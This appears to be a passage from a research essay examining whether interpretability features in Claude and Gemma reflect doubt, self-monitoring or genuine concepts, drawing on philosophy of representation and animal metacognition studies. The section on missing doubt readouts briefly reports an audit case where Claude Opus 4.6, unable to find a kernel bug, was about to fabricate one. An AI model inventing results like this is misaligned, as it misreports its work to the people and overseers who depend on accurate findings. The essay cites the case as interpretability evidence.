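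The experiment therefore shows that Claude's report depends on the injected state. It does not show that Claude can tell whether anything was injected, because the researchers made the claim of detection for it. The "elephant" answer shows that Claude will name a thought even when none was injected. To measure detection, researchers would have to let Claude answer freely and use injections in only some of the trials. If Claude claimed to notice something in half of the trials with an injection and half of those without, its claims would carry no information about whether an injection had occurred.

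Claude might also name the injected word correctly for a simpler reason. A J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes its word more likely at some point. When Claude reports a detected thought and has to name it, it might use the most available word without representing that word as a thought of its own. Researchers could test this by injecting "lightning" and asking Claude to name any word at random. If it says "lightning" just as often, the original answers are poor evidence of introspection.

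### The missing readouts for doubt

None of the paper's reported readouts concern confidence or doubt about an answer. The closest case is from a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel and was about to invent one, and "panic" appeared in the readout when the model changed its plan. That may be a reaction to failing, but it is not an estimate of whether an answer is right.

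The absence is weak evidence that Claude has no such signal, because the researchers chose which prompts and readouts to present. They also warn that some readouts make no sense to them, and that they have not measured how often this happens. Someone who reads many lists of 25 words will sometimes find a fitting word by chance. The "damn" result is more convincing than the counting example mainly because the researchers then counted how often the word appeared in a fixed set of trials.

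The lens may also miss doubt because it only has directions for single tokens. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and "I may have the wrong year" has no token of its own. The list of tokens the lens produces doesn't show how the words fit together either. If "wrong" and "answer" both appear, the answer could be the model's, the user's or one in a textbook.

The model may also use its uncertainty without any word for it entering the J-space. When Claude continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it breaks the lines in about the right place, so it must keep track of their length, but no numbers appear in the readouts. Numbers do appear when someone asks how long a line is, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changes the answer from 46 to 65. The same kind of swap has no effect on where Claude breaks the lines. Confidence might similarly influence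 which answer the model gives but appear in the readouts only when someone asks how sure the model is.

### Global availability without self-monitoring

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the J-lens results, including Dehaene, who helped develop the neuronal version of the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) distinguish two properties that they think a conscious machine would need. Global availability means the system can select a piece of information and use it flexibly for many purposes. Self-monitoring means the system gathers information about itself, such as its errors and the limits of its knowledge, and uses this in its reasoning.

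The researchers consider the evidence for global availability clear. It comes from the swaps and from hidden assessments, such as "fake" when Claude reads fabricated search results. They call the same assessments only "preliminary signatures" of self-monitoring. In their view, the base model has global availability but does not seem to have self-monitoring. This distinction is useful for interpreting the lens, because a word can be available to many processes without being about the model.

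Several of the tests they propose come from research on human consciousness, and Gurnee and colleagues adapted one of them during their exchange. Claude read a sentence that implied a country without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked to, but it made Claude name France about five times as often when it was supposed to name a different country. Removing another country's vector had a much smaller effect.

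Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the way the prefrontal cortex suppresses an automatic response. It looks like control in the psychologists' sense, since Claude uses a representation of a word to avoid saying it. However, to avoid France, Claude must first work out which country to exclude. The vector may be needed for that reasoning step, like "spider" in the question about legs, without Claude monitoring what it is about to say.

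The most direct test of self-monitoring has yet to be done. Dehaene and Naccache want to know whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence, its errors and the boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't. They describe the "damn" result, which came after their first draft, as something similar, but it doesn't measure any of these things, because copying a sentence involves no uncertain answer.

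Researchers could run such a test on open models, since Gurnee and colleagues have released their code. They could start at the line break after an answer, where Kumaran and colleagues found Gemma's evaluation of what it had just written. If words such as "wrong" or "unsure" ranked higher there after wrong answers than after right ones of equal difficulty, without any request to check, the lens would have detected a signal about the model's own performance. Swapping "unsure" for "certain" would then show whether the signal affects the model's behavior, such as whether it still looks up the answer.

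## Arguments for and against calling these features cognitive concepts

Even if a feature passes every test described so far, people could still disagree about whether to call it "doubt" or "knowledge". Machine learning researchers may call any activation a "representation", but philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for a state whose content helps explain what a system does. Some of these philosophers have turned this idea into tests that researchers can run on a language model.

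### What it takes to represent something

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* starts from three widely accepted conditions for representation. A system's activations represent a property of its inputs if they carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. For example, the task might be judging whether sentences are grammatical, and the property might be whether a word is a noun or a verb.

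A probe tests for information. Learning the activation h reduces uncertainty about the property Z by the mutual information

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Suppose a model knows half of the names in a set, and a feature is active on 80% of the unknown names and 10% of the known ones. Someone guessing whether a given name is unknown starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Seeing whether the feature is active removes about 0.40 bits of it on average.

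To test whether a model uses an activation's information about a property Z, a researcher reduces that information without changing the rest and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, removing the information about whether the subject is singular should make the model split its probability between "is" and "are" after "The man with the children". If the model switches to "was" and "were" instead, the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

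The test for misrepresentation works in the opposite direction. Suppose a model rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting the part of the activation that encodes this should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. They also apply to parts of a system, so a component of Gemma might represent something without Gemma as a whole believing anything.

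Philosophers disagree about the third condition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that Fred Dretske held that a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. A theory that equated representing with carrying information in this sense would leave no room for error. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain why systems fail, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

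### The known-name feature under Harding's conditions

The known-name feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B is a good test case because they measured and manipulated both it and its counterpart for unknown names.

The known-name feature clearly carries information, since it separates names the model can answer questions about from names it can't. But Harding's properties belong to the input, whereas being known is a relation between a name and a model. Ferrando and colleagues dealt with this by labeling the names according to the model's own answers.

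The evidence that the model uses this information is good but uneven. Strengthening the known-name feature increased attention to the name, but Harding's test involves removing information. The experiment that removed the unknown-name direction is closer to that test. Refusals fell sharply, as one would expect if the model no longer represented the name as unfamiliar, but this result can't show whether other information survived. Harding criticises a similar method, which repeatedly removes the directions that linear probes rely on, because directions for different properties can overlap. Some directions must overlap in a model with more features than dimensions.

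Misrepresentation is the hardest condition to judge, because it depends on what the feature is supposed to represent. Lindsey and colleagues found similar features active in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper by other researchers, and inhibiting them eventually made the model decline to answer. If the features represent that the model knows the answer, this was a misrepresentation, and correcting it improved the output, as Harding's test requires. But if they represent only that the name is familiar, they were accurate and the model's mistake came later.

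The same problem arises in Gemma, where the unknown-name feature is active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan". This is correct if the feature is about the string of letters, which must be rare, but probably a mistake if it is about whether the model knows the person the writer meant.

Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of two properties the activations represent if no intervention can change the information about one while preserving the other. Familiarity can occur without knowledge, though, so researchers could still settle this case. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* includes a suggestive example. Answering in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet steering its entity features still worked on this wrong answer. So the effect of the features doesn't seem to depend on whether what the model recalls is true.

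### Standards for belief

An internal state must meet more conditions to count as a belief than to count as a representation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for internal states that mark statements as true or false. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The known-name feature doesn't mark statements as true or false, but one can treat it as a possible belief that the model has facts about a name.

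| Standard | What it asks | The known-name feature |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Good on the names used to test it; active on only 6% of songs released after training |
| Coherence | It respects logic and survives rewording | Doubtful |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | Good across players, films, cities and songs |
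| Use | It guides the output as a belief would | Strong for recalling facts, weak for what the model says about its knowledge |

Coherence is doubtful because the two features don't behave like a statement and its negation. A name is either known or unknown, so one might expect exactly one feature to be active, but neither was active on at least 41% of the songs released after training. A believer can be undecided, so this isn't a contradiction. Herrmann and Levinstein would also want to test combined statements. The signals for knowing each of two films should determine the signal for knowing both, but a feature read at the end of a single name can't show whether they do.

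A person who believes they have never heard of a player will normally say so when asked. Gemma tended to claim to know unknown players, and steering the signal changed this only slightly. The signal regulates recall but has little influence on what the model reports about its recall, which makes it look more like recognition than a belief about the model's own knowledge.

### The case for calling them concepts

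Those who call these features cognitive concepts argue that a concept explains the results better than a collection of surface cues. Claude's code error feature was active on several kinds of fault in languages with different syntax. Steering it had effects that one could have predicted from its label, including a corrected spelling. In Gemma, the unknown-name direction affects both how the model retrieves facts and whether it declines to answer. An explanation based on surface cues would need different cues for different domains, and it would be a coincidence that changing one vector had appropriate effects on several processes.

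Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition from Freiesleben that covers much of this argument. A part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. Freiesleben's example is a part that is active whenever a network adds; if it is removed, the network can no longer solve addition problems it used to solve. Claude's addition feature comes close, because strengthening it made the model add when it should have multiplied. This shows that the feature can cause addition, but not that addition fails without it, as Freiesleben's example requires.

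In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) place such findings in a three-level framework. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms a feature that connects different appearances of the same thing. It understands the state of the world when it links features through facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them, such as a procedure for adding instead of a list of sums. On this view, a feature's breadth is evidence of conceptual understanding, the lowest level.

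### Cues and labels

Critics reply that a feature may track something that merely accompanies the concept. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example from earlier research on probes for true statements. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when the researchers added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. More data can't exclude every alternative explanation, because the true statements on any list of settled facts are also easy to verify online, and a probe may be tracking that combination rather than truth alone.

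Those who call these features concepts can reply that learning from examples always leaves rival interpretations open, even when working out what a child means by "dog". Crossed tests and interventions rule out rivals one at a time, and after enough of them only far-fetched ones remain. This reply is fair for the code error feature, which passed several such tests, but much weaker for features labelled "uncertainty", because hardly anyone has run a crossed test on them.

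Labels cause a different problem, because they import human concepts. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained that programmers named a procedure "UNDERSTAND" and then treated the name as evidence of what it did. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented understanding.

Ferrando and colleagues describe a feature worth renaming. They searched the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, for features that differed between right and wrong answers. They measured the features just before the answer began and excluded questions the model had declined to answer. The best feature, which they call "unknown", separated right from wrong answers about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on news reports in which the cause of a fire is still under investigation or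 the police have not disclosed a man's condition.

Feature G0034, labelled "unknown", is a direction that is active on reports of missing information and tends to be more active before wrong answers. It could be a concept of ignorance that the model applies both to others, such as the police, and to itself. It could also represent the topic of missing information and happen to activate on obscure questions. The evidence fits both explanations, but the label "unknown" can lead readers to conclude that the model has registered the limits of its own knowledge.

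A label can still be a good hypothesis, and researchers at Anthropic have recommended treating automated labels as hypotheses. Researchers disagree about whether to expect human concepts in a model. Ronge and colleagues cite reviewers who see no principled reason for features to be interpretable by humans, and contrast this view with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that cognitive systems in general converge on similar concepts. If that hypothesis is right, psychological labels are a sensible first guess, but each implication of a label still needs its own test. For instance, labeling a feature "unknown" rather than "reports of missing information" implies that it should become less active once the model has learned the answer.

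### Inference and understanding

Human concepts also support inferences. Someone who doubts that a bridge opened in 1912 can infer that it may have opened in another year and that an old newspaper might help. According to conceptual role theories, these inferential connections give a concept its content. A feature that is active on the right occasions but has none of these connections would be a detector rather than a concept.

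Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that we usually explain people's behaviour by their propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or doubting that something is the case. Sparse autoencoders mostly identify concepts, and a list of active concepts doesn't show which attitudes the model has. If the features for "bridge", "1912" and "uncertainty" are all active, the model might doubt that the bridge opened in 1912, or it might be confident that historians doubt it. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes, as a goal for the field.

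Tracing the connections between features can answer part of this objection. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a medical case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. If the model were only repeating common phrases, the connections should run directly from the prompt's words to that symptom. In the traced graph, features for the patient's condition activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and for a rival diagnosis. The preeclampsia feature then activated features for symptoms that would confirm that diagnosis. The paper concludes that such a graph can justify trust for this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

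Features for doubt have far fewer known connections. In Haiku, features for known names suppress the default refusal, and in Gemma, features for unknown names reduce attention to the name. Nobody has traced a path from a feature for doubt about a particular claim to a conclusion that the claim may be false, or to a search for evidence. Until someone does, it is safer to call these features signals than concepts.

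Other critics accept the connections but deny that they amount to understanding. Some argue that a language model cannot really know anything because it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was optimised for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. Tracking the truth could similarly help a model predict text.

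A more careful version of the argument is that a system could copy the whole functional role of a concept and still not understand it. Experiments on features can't refute this, because they only provide evidence about function. They can show how similar the function is, but Beckmann and Queloz concede that models often run several unlike mechanisms in parallel, so a principled circuit may work alongside shallow shortcuts. Even on a purely functional view, then, a model may understand one question and rely on a shortcut for the next.

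### Animals that decline hard trials

Whether a feature is a concept and whether it is metacognitive are separate questions. The code error feature could be a full concept of a bug and have nothing to do with the model's own states. The closest precedent for the question about metacognition is the dispute over whether animals have it.

In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues reported an experiment in which a dolphin made one response to a tone of 2,100 hertz and another to any lower tone. A third response let it skip the trial. The dolphin skipped mostly when the tone was just below 2,100 hertz, where it made the most mistakes. Smith and colleagues took this as evidence that the dolphin monitored its own uncertainty.

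Peter Carruthers, in *Meta-cognition in Animals: A Skeptical Look* (2008), argues that first-order states are enough to explain such behaviour. By this he means states that are about the world and not about the animal's own mind. Suppose a right answer is worth one fish, a wrong one costs as much as losing a fish, and skipping is worth 0.3 of a fish. If the dolphin's degree of belief in the likelier tone is p, the expected value of answering is

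$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

Skipping is better when 2p − 1 is below 0.3, which means p is below 0.65. The dolphin therefore skips hard trials because of how strongly it believes something about the tone, and it needs no belief about that belief. Carruthers adds a gatekeeping mechanism that delays action when two options are almost equally attractive and makes the animal look for more information or another option. It responds to the animal's states without representing them.

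Other results are harder to explain by perceptual difficulty. Robert Hampton (2001) showed monkeys a picture and, after a delay but before a memory test appeared, let them choose between taking the test and receiving a smaller guaranteed reward. They did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they were forced to take, and they declined the test more often when Hampton had shown no picture. The monkeys may have been monitoring their memory by checking whether they remembered the picture. But a strong memory might also have prompted the choice directly, just as hunger makes an animal eat without any judgement that it is hungry.

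Joëlle Proust defends a position between these two. She argues that an animal can evaluate its own mental activity through feelings of confidence or ease, without having any concept of belief or memory. Her view is close to the functional definition of a metacognitive feature used here, which doesn't require the model to represent its beliefs as beliefs.

### When a model declines

Language models raise the same dispute, and the first-order account of them can be even simpler. Suppose a model chooses among four answers and "I don't know", and that declining always scores 2. When the answers score 5, 0, 0 and 0, the model gives the top answer a probability of 93% and declining 5%. When they score 1.5, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0, the top answer gets only 20%, and declining becomes the most likely choice at 34%. The model declines exactly when no answer stands out, although nothing in it measures uncertainty.

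To distinguish this from monitoring, researchers need to change the candidate signal without changing the answers' scores. But a feature that simply promotes the words "I don't know" would also change how often the model declines, so they should repeat the test with a response the model has never learned to use when unsure, such as a made-up command that reveals a hint. The prompt would explain what the command does but not when to use it.

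| The researcher strengthens the signal, answer scores unchanged | First-order account | The feature only promotes declining | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may answer or decline | no change | declines more | declines more |
| The model may answer or use the new hint command | no change | no change | asks for more hints |

In the steering experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma declined more often when steered towards low confidence. This experiment comes closest to the upper row, but the steering also moved probability away from the four answers, so the result doesn't exclude the first-order account. Comparable evidence for the lower row is missing.

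Fleming and Daw call confidence second-order if it comes from a partly separate evaluation of the response, but such an evaluation could still be first-order in Carruthers's sense. For example, after answering "Sydney", a model might evaluate the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which is about Australia, not the model. Gemma's signal at the line break after an answer fits this description, because a probe trained on Gemma's own answers also worked on wrong answers written by GPT-4o.

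So even the result in the table that favours monitoring would not meet Carruthers's strictest requirement. The signal might reflect how scarce facts about this player are, and the model might ask for a hint for that reason. To show that the signal concerns the model's own knowledge, researchers would need cases where a fact is widely available but the model doesn't know it, such as a famous fact deliberately left out of training. If the signal does concern the model's own knowledge, it should be strong in those cases.

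### Conscious experience

None of these criteria includes experience. Harding's conditions apply to parts of a system, and Chalmers uses a broad notion of attitude that doesn't presuppose consciousness. Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition lists metacognitive experience, which includes the feeling of knowing, separately from metacognitive knowledge and regulation. The experiments on features concern regulation. A feature could control when a model declines to answer even if the model doesn't experience being unsure.

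A lack of metacognition also would not by itself show that a system has no experiences. Even if Carruthers is right about dolphins, they may still feel pain.

According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state, so evidence that a model represents its own uncertainty would bear on whether it is conscious. A signal that merely regulates refusals would probably not be enough. On theories that tie consciousness to biology, neither finding would matter. A researcher who draws conclusions about experience from a feature therefore also has to defend one of these theories, and the feature provides no evidence about which of them is true.
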